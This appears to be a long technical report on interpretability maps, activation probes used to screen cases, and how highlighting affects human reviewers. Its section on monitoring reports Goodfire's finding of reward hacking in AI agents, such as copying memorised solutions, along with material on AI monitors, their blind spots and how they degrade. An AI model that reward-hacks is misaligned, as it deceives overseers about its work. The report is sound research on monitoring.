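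Attention did provide a useful lead in another case. A model had missed a tumour, and its attention was concentrated on fat, which suggested that the fat was causing the error. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues confirmed this by removing the fat from the image, after which the model detected the tumour.

Some models are designed to show whether each patch raises or lowers the prediction, which attention weights alone don't show. Afonso and colleagues describe one such method, additive multiple instance learning, which scores each weighted patch and then adds up the scores, instead of adding up the weighted patches and scoring the total. In their lung cancer test, a modified additive model had an AUC of 0.96, slightly below the ordinary attention model's 0.97.

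### Clef-flash detects defects without pointing at them

Cloudflare's Clef-flash answers a question about an image by giving a probability for each option, without writing any text. A large network, the backbone, processes the image and the question, and a small decision head computes the answer. The head has its own attention over the image, which a factory might display to show workers where a defect is. In *Deciding Without Pointing*, Lee (2026) tested whether this attention locates defects, mainly on MVTec AD, a public set of product photos with outlined defects.

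Lee's main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two defective images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two good ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The defective image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

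Clef-flash had an image AUROC of 0.924, so it usually gave defective products a higher defect probability than good ones. AUROC measures only this ranking. At the default threshold, the model caught 44% of the defective test images. A threshold set using thirty normal images raised this to 71%, with false alarms on 3.6% of good products.

Lee calculated the AUROC for heat maps within each defective image, so it is the probability that a random defect pixel scores higher than a random normal pixel in the same image.

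| Map | Pixel AUROC |
|---|---|
| Decision head's attention | 0.391 |
| Head's attention from another image of the same product | 0.561 |
| Bright spot at the centre of every image | 0.760 |
| Backbone's attention from the question to the image | 0.863 |

The centre spot is a trivial baseline that does well because defects in these photos tend to lie near the middle. A map could therefore score 0.7 without containing any information about the defect. The head's attention did worse than both this baseline and chance.

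Using another image's map tests whether a map contains information about the particular image. If attention only followed the usual shape and position of a product, swapping the maps of two bottles would make little difference. For the head, another image's map worked better than the image's own. Lee could not explain why, and advises against inverting the map. The attention was reliably below chance for only about half of the 15 products, and in a larger version of the model it was slightly above chance.

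Lee also hid all the image tokens from the head's attention. The image AUROC did not change, and no image received a different verdict at the default threshold, so the head doesn't need to attend to the defect to classify the image. The backbone processes the image before the head runs, and Lee thinks the information reaches the decision through a few summary vectors.

### Changing the question and replacing the defect

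The backbone's attention looks much more useful, but its score depended on the request. The default request described an industrial inspection and asked whether the product had a defect. Lee kept the images and changed the request:

| Request | Backbone's attention, pixel AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.862 |
| Inspection context, "Does this image show a [product]?" | 0.708 |
| Inspection context, "Is this image in color?" | 0.613 |
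| No inspection context, "Does this image show a [product]?" | 0.271 |
| No inspection context, "Is this image in color?" | 0.314 |

The centre spot scored about 0.76 on these images, so only the default request beat it. The drop means a factory can't reword the request and assume the map still works. It isn't a fault in itself, because a map of defects should change when nobody asks about defects. The head's attention stayed between 0.383 and 0.391 under every request, so its map barely depended on what Lee asked.

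To test what the decision depended on, Lee divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and replaced blocks with the matching blocks from a similar photo of a normal product. Replacing all the defect blocks reversed the verdict on 76% of the images that the model had flagged. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen defect-free blocks reversed it on only 3%. Clef-flash therefore depended on the defect region in these images, although its head's attention did not point there.

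Lee then replaced blocks one at a time and compared the effects on the decision with each map. The rank correlation was −0.016 for the head's attention and 0.030 for the backbone's. The backbone's attention can thus locate a defect but hardly predicts which blocks influence the decision. Redundancy may partly explain this, since a scratch that crosses three blocks is still visible after one is replaced. The results also depended on how Lee replaced the blocks. When Lee blurred them or filled them in artificially, the blocks' measured effects located the defect little better than chance.

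A factory that wants to locate defects has better options, as Lee's comparison on part of MVTec AD shows:

| Method | What it needs | Pixel AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clef-flash about nine regions | Nine more questions | 0.816 |
| Read the backbone's best layer | Labelled images to choose the layer | 0.888 |
| Retrain the head to attend to defects | Artificial defects and training | 0.896 |
| Compare the backbone's activations with normal images | 60 normal images and labelled images to choose the layer | 0.933 |
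| PatchCore, a dedicated defect detector | 16 normal images | 0.979 |

PatchCore also took about 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 0.6 for Clef-flash. Training can make attention more plausible without making it more faithful. Retraining the head produced a much better map, but the new attention still barely correlated with the effects of replacing blocks, and detection became slightly worse.

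### What separates the two cases

The contrast between the tissue and factory-product results involves more than the type of image. The glioma model learned from regions that people had marked, and its map came from classifying patches. Cloudflare's description of how it trained Clef-flash's head mentions no requirement that the head attend to defects.

The models also differ in how attention affects the prediction. In attention-based multiple instance learning, a patch with a weight of zero contributes nothing to z, so all the information the classifier receives about the slide depends on the weights. In Clef-flash, the image can affect the decision without passing through the head's attention. The tests on slides showed that a map can be unfaithful even when the model uses its weights to compute the prediction.

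### Four checks for a new map

A user can adapt Lee's controls to other systems:

1. **Compare the map with a trivial baseline.** For photos this can be a spot at the centre, and for slides it can be all the tissue. A map that doesn't beat the baseline saves the inspector no searching.
2. **Score another image's map against the same outline.** If it does about as well, the map shows where such regions usually are, much as attention in the driving model may have followed the vehicle ahead out of habit.
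3. **Change the question.** If the map stays the same, it probably doesn't show what the user asked about. A slide classifier has no question to change, but running it on healthy slides can similarly reveal bright regions that have nothing to do with tumours.
4. **Remove the region, then remove a random region of the same size.** The prediction should change much more in the first case. In *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026), removing the top-scoring 10% of patches lowered a model's AUC from 0.973 to 0.835, while random removal lowered it only to 0.961. Those scores measured each patch's support for a class and were not attention weights.

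The first two checks require outlined images, but the removal check can use the map's top-scoring region instead. Someone who only wants to know where to look can rely mainly on the first two checks, plus a measurement of how many regions the map misses. Anyone who presents the region as the reason for a prediction needs the removal check. The blue-square model's map highlighted tumours, so it would probably pass the first two checks, but it fails the removal check.

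Users also need to repeat the checks after retraining. For *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) trained 100 copies of each of several attention models on artificial data, changing only the random seed. They knew which items determined each label, so they could measure how well attention found those items, using AUROC. On the simplest task, every copy had perfect validation accuracy, but for one model design the AUROC of the best and worst copies differed by 0.74. Combining the attention of 20 models with different designs eliminated poor maps on seven of nine tasks. On the hardest task, it reduced their share from 69% to 15%.

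## Using internal scores to choose which cases get reviewed

A bank with 10,000 loan files must choose which ones a person will read before anyone can look for the right passages. This choice requires one score per file instead of one per passage. Companies that run AI models face the same choice on a much larger scale. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) mentions an investigation by Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read.

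Probes suit this job because they reuse activations the model already computes. The argument that a reliable score needs no explanation applies to whole files as well as passages. But when bad cases are rare, reliability is harder to achieve and much harder to measure.

### How a probe scores a whole input

To train a probe, the bank needs files that someone has labelled, with y = 1 if the borrower broke a term of the loan and y = 0 if not. A language model processes each file, and the bank records the activation vector aₛ at every token s in one layer. A linear probe has a learned vector θ and a learned number b. It scores every token, averages the scores over all S tokens, and converts the average into a number between 0 and 1:

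f = (1/S) Σ θ·aₛ

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(f + b)))

Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts θ and b to make this loss as small as possible, on average over the labelled files:

loss = −y·ln(p) − (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)

A bad file adds 0.11 to the total if p is 0.9, but 2.3 if p is 0.1.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It has two learned vectors, q and v:

f = Σ wₛ(v·aₛ), with wₛ = exp(q·aₛ) / Σⱼ exp(q·aⱼ)

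Here v scores each token and q determines how much that token counts. These weights belong to the probe and are separate from the language model's attention weights.

The bank then flags every file whose p exceeds a threshold τ. The right value of τ depends on how bad each kind of error is, so training doesn't determine it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. They gave missed cyberattack requests a weight of 5 and false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, because attacks are very rare and they wanted to almost never flag ordinary users.

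When bad cases are rare, there are also few examples to train on. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam probes on 1 to 10 spam emails. Using 1,750 harmless emails, rather than one for each spam email, raised the average AUROC by 0.045. This advantage disappeared with 50 or more spam emails. Adding spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but adding too much made the probes worse, possibly because they began to fit the style of the generated text.

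### Why most flagged files are harmless

Suppose 100 of the bank's 10,000 files contain a breach. The probe flags 90% of those files (its recall) and 5% of the harmless files (its false-alarm rate).

| | Bad files | Harmless files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 15% of the flagged files are bad, because the probe also flags 5% of the good files, which far outnumber the bad ones. On a test set where half the files are bad, the same probe would have a precision of 95%. Researchers often use such balanced test sets, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did, so precision measured on one is a poor guide to precision on a real stream.

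The probe is still useful. Reviewers read 585 files instead of 10,000 and find 90 of the 100 breaches, whereas 585 files picked at random would contain about six.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to find conversations that could have serious consequences, such as ones where a chatbot gives medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts in matched pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. A classifier that only counted words could tell the two kinds apart with 89% accuracy, and the team removed texts dominated by giveaway words such as "trivial".

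The researchers tested the probes on about 6,500 texts from six other datasets, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health and requests for harmful help. GPT-4o labelled these too. When the researchers labelled a sample themselves, their labels matched GPT-4o's 87% of the time and each other's 78% of the time. The GPT-4o labels are therefore reasonable, but a probe could still score well partly by reproducing GPT-4o's particular way of labelling texts as high-stakes.

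The attention probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an average AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.929 for asking the same model directly whether a conversation was high-stakes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

The difference in computation is far larger. By the team's formulas, the probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a monitor based on Llama 3.1 8B and 140 billion for one based on the 70B model. The probe's figure excludes the computation needed to produce the activations, on the assumption that Llama 3.3 70B is already processing the conversation for the user.

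Half of the test texts were high-stakes. If only 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 99 false alarms. The probe would flag 142 conversations, 43 of them high-stakes, and miss 57. The best monitor would flag 154 and miss 45. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. If a flag only triggers a further check, they consider a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40% acceptable, and the probe catches many more cases at that level. But that would mean about 2,000 to 4,000 false alarms in this example, so the next check would have to be automated.

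As few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used noticeably improved them, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted monitor. The bank could therefore start with generated files and add real ones as reviewers label them.

### What a working probe responds to

You can't tell from high accuracy on a test set which feature of the text a probe has learned to detect. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets used in training, but detected only between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts in two collections from outside those datasets.

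The team then had GPT-4o remove the harm from malicious prompts without changing their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded them to remove the typical structure as well, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original test, so a classifier could pass that test without detecting harm.

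McKenzie and colleagues ran a similar comparison, and their attention probe did far better on unfamiliar test sets than a classifier based on word statistics. The training data may explain why probes did better here than in Wang and colleagues' comparison. McKenzie and colleagues used pairs that covered similar situations in a similar style, while Wang and colleagues combined separate public datasets, in which malicious and harmless prompts probably differ in style too. Even so, single words could mislead the attention probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and removing the word "emergency" reversed the result.

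The highest-scoring tokens may not explain what a probe is detecting. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that the top-scoring tokens for harm included "say", "top" and "stopped". A natural language autoencoder would give a description, though a fallible one, but a probe outputs only a number. Changing the input and watching the score is therefore often the most practical way to learn what the probe responds to.

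### Inputs much longer than the training examples

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes mainly on prompts shorter than 10,000 tokens and tested them on other kinds of input, including long prompts that were mostly code and could reach about a million tokens. Some of the long prompts had a harmful request before, after or within the code.

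| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% |
| Maximum over tokens | 15% | 0.4% | 31% | 8% |
| Windowed attention probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9% | 1.3% | 29% | 1.2% |
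| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |

An invented example shows why the first two probes fail on long inputs. Suppose a harmful request contains 20 tokens that each score 4, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a 40-token prompt, the average is 1.5, which indicates an attack. In a million-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1.

An attention probe can give the 20 tokens more weight, but only up to a limit. If q·a is 8 for those tokens and 0 for the others, each of the 20 gets about 3,000 times the weight of any other token. Together they get nearly all the weight in the short prompt, where the score is about 4, but less than 6% in the long one, where the score is about −0.7.

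Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores high by chance, a million-token prompt has a 63% chance of containing at least one such token. A version of this probe with 20 heads instead of 10 raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The probe that the team selected lies between these two designs. It computes the attention-weighted average separately in every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result:

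f = maxₜ [Σ wₛ(v·aₛ) / Σ wₛ], with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t

In the example, a window inside the request scores 4 no matter how much code surrounds it, while a single stray token has less effect because its neighbours count too. The actual probe uses ten heads and first passes the activations through a small network. Designing this probe required knowing how a probe combines tokens, but not what the activations represent. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but made training 22 times as expensive.

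Neither fix solved the problem of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The two best probes for long inputs still missed more than a quarter of these attacks, perhaps partly because the training data included only 41 such attacks. No single probe was best on every kind of input, so the bank would have to test a probe on each kind of file it expects to receive.

### Adding a second check

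A flag can trigger a slower and more accurate check before anyone reads the case. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that uses this approach to block harmful requests. Its first stage passes suspicious exchanges on for further checking instead of refusing them, so it can flag more traffic without refusing too many users. Together with other improvements, this arrangement reduced the computation for checking by a factor of 5.4. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar sequence for internal monitoring, with probes first, then a model-based reviewer and automated investigation, and then people.

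Suppose the bank puts its 585 flagged files through a second check that also has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the two checks err independently, the second keeps 81 of the 90 bad files and about 25 of the 495 harmless ones. Reviewers then have about 106 files to read, and 77% of them are bad. The second check misses nine more breaches, for a total of 19.

Two checks are independent if a mistake by the first doesn't make the second more likely to make the same mistake. They aren't independent if both react to the same misleading feature. For instance, half of the false alarms might be files that mention a "default interest rate", a standard clause that sounds like a missed payment. If the second check also flags all of these, at least 248 harmless files remain, and only about a quarter of the files that reach reviewers are bad. If the two checks make the same errors, the second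 removes nothing and reviewers still have 585 files.

Shared errors also make the second check less useful when the bank uses it to look for missed breaches. If the two checks' errors were independent, running the second check on the 9,415 unflagged files would find nine of the ten missed breaches and raise about 470 new false alarms. If both checks missed the same ten files, it would find none.

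Some evidence suggests that probes and language-model monitors make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues sent a language model only the cases with probe scores closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B worked about as well as using that model on every case. Some monitors that were worse than the probe on their own still improved the combined result, which would be hard to explain if they only repeated the probe's errors. But one small monitor made the result much worse, and no combination beat the strongest monitor alone.

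The median is a sensible place to look for uncertain cases only because half of the test cases were high-stakes. In the bank's stream, the median file is almost certainly harmless, and most doubtful files should have scores much closer to the top. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this rule in a deployed system.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead. Their system treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those that score above the upper one as attacks, and it sends the rest to Gemini. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide.

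### Monitoring for reward hacking

Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, built probes to detect reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a high score without doing the task as intended. An agent might copy a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem itself. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks.

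The company located the signal with simple synthetic examples of code, using a method called difference in means:

d = (average activation on examples with the property) − (average activation on examples without it)

The dot product d·a then measures how far a new activation points in that direction. To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One described computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use, and another described an image model that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither text is code, so the signal seems broader than the examples used to find it. But the strongest examples can make a signal's meaning look clearer than it is, as they did for some attention heads.

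Belinkov warns that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use. This warning also applies to the claim in Goodfire's title that models "know" when they are reward hacking.

Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning miss, and that the probes generalize well beyond their training data. The first result matters more for a combined system, because it means the two kinds of monitor don't miss all the same cases.

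Reward hacking was common enough in these runs to change the results of screening. If half of 10,000 runs involve it, a probe with the bank's error rates flags 4,750 runs, 95% of them correctly, and misses 500 others that do involve it. At that rate, picking out individual runs for a person to read makes little sense. Goodfire suggests pausing runs while the cheating is under way and finding the broken or impossible tasks that encourage it.

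### Auditing the unflagged cases

To look for its ten missed breaches, the bank could read 500 of the 9,415 unflagged files at random, but that sample would contain only 0.53 bad files on average:

500 × 10/9,415 ≈ 0.53

A sample of 500 would have a 58% chance of containing no missed breaches. Finding none wouldn't establish that recall is high. If the probe had missed about 55 breaches, recall would be only 62%, but the sample would have a 5% chance of containing none of them. This audit can reveal a very bad probe, but it can't distinguish a recall of 90% from one of 75%.

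Reading the files just below the threshold is more efficient than reading a random sample if the score is informative there. Suppose five of the ten missed breaches are among the 500 highest-scoring unflagged files. Reading those 500 would find all five. But the other five might be of a kind that the probe doesn't respond to, and only a random sample gives each of them a chance of being read. The bank therefore needs to do both, pooling the random samples over many months.

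Another option is to compare the score with a stronger classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method in which Anthropic's Claude writes a short safety assessment after each response, including a priority for human review. The assessment is text, not an internal score, but it serves the same purpose. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

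These figures exclude harmful conversations that both methods missed. If the stronger classifier finds 80% of all harmful conversations and raises no false alarms, the true recall of the self-assessments could be anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on how many of the remaining 20% they catch. They seem to catch some, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

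OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These sources provide many known bad cases, which random audits rarely do, but they can be used to measure recall only for kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already seen or imagined.

### When the model or its use changes

A score may stop tracking its target once the model or an adversary adapts to it, though routine maintenance can cause problems much sooner. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

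In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and tested the unchanged probes again. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, caused drops of that size in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests across all updates, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

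A probe keeps producing scores after such an update, so the bank would notice the change only if it measured recall again. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had usually moved the relevant direction without erasing it. In a further test, realigning the activations, which requires no new labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The bank would still need labelled files to confirm that the repair had worked on its own probe.

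Smaller technical changes seem to matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that probes on a fixed prompt are robust to changes in numerical precision and in the number of inputs processed together. But such changes can alter the text a model generates, so a probe that scores the model's answers may give a different result for the same request.

Replacing the model altogether is harder, because a probe trained on one model's activations typically needs fresh labels to work on another. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested whether probes could be transferred using only unlabelled text. Simple probes based on the difference between two averages, the method Goodfire used to find its signal, transferred best and matched or beat probes trained with a more elaborate procedure.

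## What highlighting does to the people who inspect

If a loan file has ten relevant passages, a filter with 80% recall highlights eight of them. The reviewer still has to recognise that those eight are relevant, and may read the rest of the file less carefully because of the highlighting. How well the process works depends on how people use the highlights, which recall and precision don't measure.

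Highlighting can lead reviewers to accept a wrong answer because the highlighted text seems to support it, or to miss something important because it wasn't highlighted. Both errors are over-reliance, but a remedy for one may not help with the other, so a study needs to measure them separately.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, prompted language models to mark the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that use them, and software then showed the marks in colour. The models wrote these marks as part of their text, so the marks did not come from attention weights or other internals. The experiment therefore tests how highlighting affects readers, not whether an internal signal picks the right words.

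Sixty-three university students each judged whether ten answers were correct, with at most two minutes per answer. The questions involved arithmetic or reading a passage, and half of the 120 answers in the pool were wrong. The students were randomly assigned to see the answers with or without highlights.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
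| Accuracy when the model was correct | 84% | 79% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 55% | 72% |

Students with highlights were about a quarter faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without them. The evidence that highlights reduced accuracy on wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that they improved it on correct ones. If the spreads that Nguyen and colleagues report are standard deviations across students, the loss is about 2.6 standard errors and the gain is less than one.

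Part of the difference may come from the scoring. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgement of "incorrect". The slower group probably ran out of time more often, which would raise its accuracy on wrong answers and lower it on correct ones.

One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two". Students accepted this wrong answer partly because the third field goal wasn't highlighted.

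Whether highlights reduce mistakes overall depends on how often the model is right. If M is the share of correct answers, the students' expected accuracy is

with highlights: 84.48M + 54.83(1 − M)

without highlights: 78.82M + 72.21(1 − M)

The two are equal when M is about 0.75. Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. Without highlights, students would wrongly reject about 191 correct answers and accept 28 wrong ones. With highlights, they would reject about 140 and accept 45. They make fewer mistakes in total but accept 17 more wrong answers, and a bank may care much more about accepting wrong answers than about rejecting correct ones.

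### Heat maps in factories and radiology

Heat maps did better in two experiments reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the regions behind the score. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of faulty items that people caught and the share of normal items that they passed.

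| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat maps did not noticeably change how long people took. They helped the factory workers follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The radiologists followed it more often whether it was right or wrong, as the students did with highlighted answers.

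The AI's error rates imply that the figures for wrong predictions rest on only five images in each experiment. On average, factory workers overruled 4.8 of the five with heat maps and 4.3 without, while radiologists overruled 2.5 with heat maps and 2.9 without. A different set of five images could have changed this pattern.

A plausible reason for the contrast is that a worker who looks at the highlighted part of a circuit board can often see whether a component is missing, while a faint shadow on an X-ray may remain ambiguous. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) cites an earlier suggestion that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify a prediction.

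Neither experiment included people working without AI, so the results don't show whether a score with a heat map is better than no AI. Factory workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who were not experts, heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers.

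The wider evidence is less favourable. Müller reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps for images and found that null effects and even harm were quite common. When people had to judge the image itself, the heat maps usually helped only if the AI was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, also reports positive and negative effects of explanations.

Müller adds that user studies typically disagree with automated measures of a map's quality, both those of how faithful the map is and those of how closely it matches the regions people would choose. The glioma maps mostly matched a specialist's judgement, but that alone doesn't show that they would improve a pathologist's decisions.

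Even the way software draws a saliency map can affect how people judge it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether maps lined up with the object in a photo. The answers depended partly on whether the map was drawn as a heat map, contour lines or a simple mask. People were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little.

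### Good and bad highlights in text

Reviewing a loan file is closer to the tasks in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019). In the main experiment, 1,337 online workers classified research abstracts and Amazon reviews. Some saw no highlights. Others saw useful highlights in 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents, and misleading or uninformative ones in the rest.

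Useful highlights saved time on two of the three tasks. For Amazon reviews, the median decision took 9.5 seconds when every document had useful highlights and 15.6 seconds without highlights. But even the best highlights did not significantly improve accuracy, and bad ones could lower it. On the Amazon task, the group with 33% useful highlights was less accurate than every other group.

The 33% group also did worse than the 0% group, whose highlights were never useful. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that workers in the 0% group learned to ignore the highlights, which also made them faster than the 33% group. A signal that is right just often enough to keep people's attention may therefore do more harm than one that is obviously useless.

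In a second experiment, workers classified longer pages of abstracts, either without highlights or with highlights of which 83% were useful. The median decision time was 23.4 seconds without highlights and 13.1 seconds with them, and median accuracy was 67% in both groups. However, only 23% of the workers assigned to unhighlighted pages did the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to highlighted pages. The unhighlighted group may have kept only its most committed workers, which could hide an accuracy benefit from highlighting.

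Ramírez and colleagues also tried highlights from three algorithms. Between 18% and 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the algorithm and the task, and none of the algorithms significantly improved accuracy. One algorithm, built to find answers to questions, highlighted a passage even when the document contained no answer. Rescaled attention maps have the same problem, since they show a bright region even on healthy tissue.

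### Missing what the display doesn't highlight

*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) studied people who correct the boxes that a vision model draws around cars, pedestrians and other objects. Each of 120 online participants reviewed 15 driving images. For half of the participants, the colour of each box showed the model's estimate of its uncertainty about the box's position, from blue (certain) to red (uncertain).

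The researchers measured quality by intersection over union, which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 100% when a participant's box matches the correct one exactly. The model's initial boxes scored 86.9%. Participants without colours raised this to 88.3% and took 26.7 seconds per image, while those with colours reached 89.0% and took 24.8 seconds.

These gains are small and partly depend on the analysis. In a model that accounts for differences between participants, the quality gain was statistically significant (p = 0.030), but the time saving was not (p = 0.086). After adjusting for the quality of the original boxes, the quality gain fell from 0.70 to 0.40 points and was no longer significant overall, though it remained significant on medium and difficult images.

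The colours had a much clearer effect on where people worked. For each unit increase in uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, the odds that a participant would edit a box fell by 36% without colours and rose by 33% with them. Participants who saw colours also edited the most certain boxes less often than the other group. This saves effort if the model's estimates are good, but a badly placed blue box is likely to go uncorrected. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest occasionally asking people to review blue boxes. Their quality measure covers only objects that already had a box, so it can't show whether colours make people overlook objects that the model missed.

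Studies of cancer screening come closer to measuring both errors because researchers deliberately misplace some cues. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) ran three experiments, each with 40 people untrained in reading mammograms. On some images, a red box marked an area as suspicious. Of the images with a cancer, 60% had the box around the cancer, 20% had it around another area, and 20% had no box. Some images without cancer also had a box in a random place.

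In the first experiment, people missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place and the most when it was in the wrong one. Boxes on healthy images led to more false alarms. A wrong cue can thus make people see a cancer where there is none or draw them away from a real one. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) discusses a possible mechanism, that people stop searching too soon after a wrong cue.

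One remedy is to show the cues only after people have searched the image themselves. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) reports that this reduced missed cancers overall without adding false alarms. When the cue was right, however, people missed slightly more cancers, 11% instead of 6%. The loan reviewer can't use this remedy for a whole file, because the highlights are meant to save them from reading all 400 passages.

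### A trial that separates the two errors

The bank could run its own trial by randomly assigning reviewers to three groups:

1. Reviewers who see no highlights.
2. Reviewers who see the 40 highest-scoring passages highlighted.
3. Reviewers who see 40 random passages highlighted in the same style.

All three groups get the same files, the same time limit and the same answers from the model, some of which are wrong. The bank needs to know in advance which answers are wrong and which passages are relevant.

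To measure the first error, the bank compares how often each group accepts wrong answers. If both groups that see highlights accept more of them than the group that sees none, colour alone persuades people, and a better signal may not solve the problem. If only the group that sees real highlights does, the content of the highlighted passages persuades them.

To measure the second error, the bank looks at relevant passages that the score missed. Suppose a file has ten relevant passages and the score highlights eight of them. Reviewers without highlights find 60% of the ten. Reviewers with highlights find 95% of the eight highlighted passages but only 30% of the other two. They find 8.2 passages on average instead of 6, so the highlights help overall. But the highlights also halve the chance of finding each unhighlighted passage, which could be the waiver that excuses the borrower. The bank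 can use random highlights to test whether any 40 coloured passages would distract reviewers this much. For that comparison, it should leave out any passage that the score missed but the random selection highlighted.

Reviewers may learn to ignore random highlights, as Ramírez and colleagues think their workers did with useless ones. The bank should therefore compare the first few files with later ones. Each group would also have to judge about 120 wrong answers to give the bank an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 28% and 45% in the student experiment. The true number is higher because judgements by the same reviewer aren't independent.

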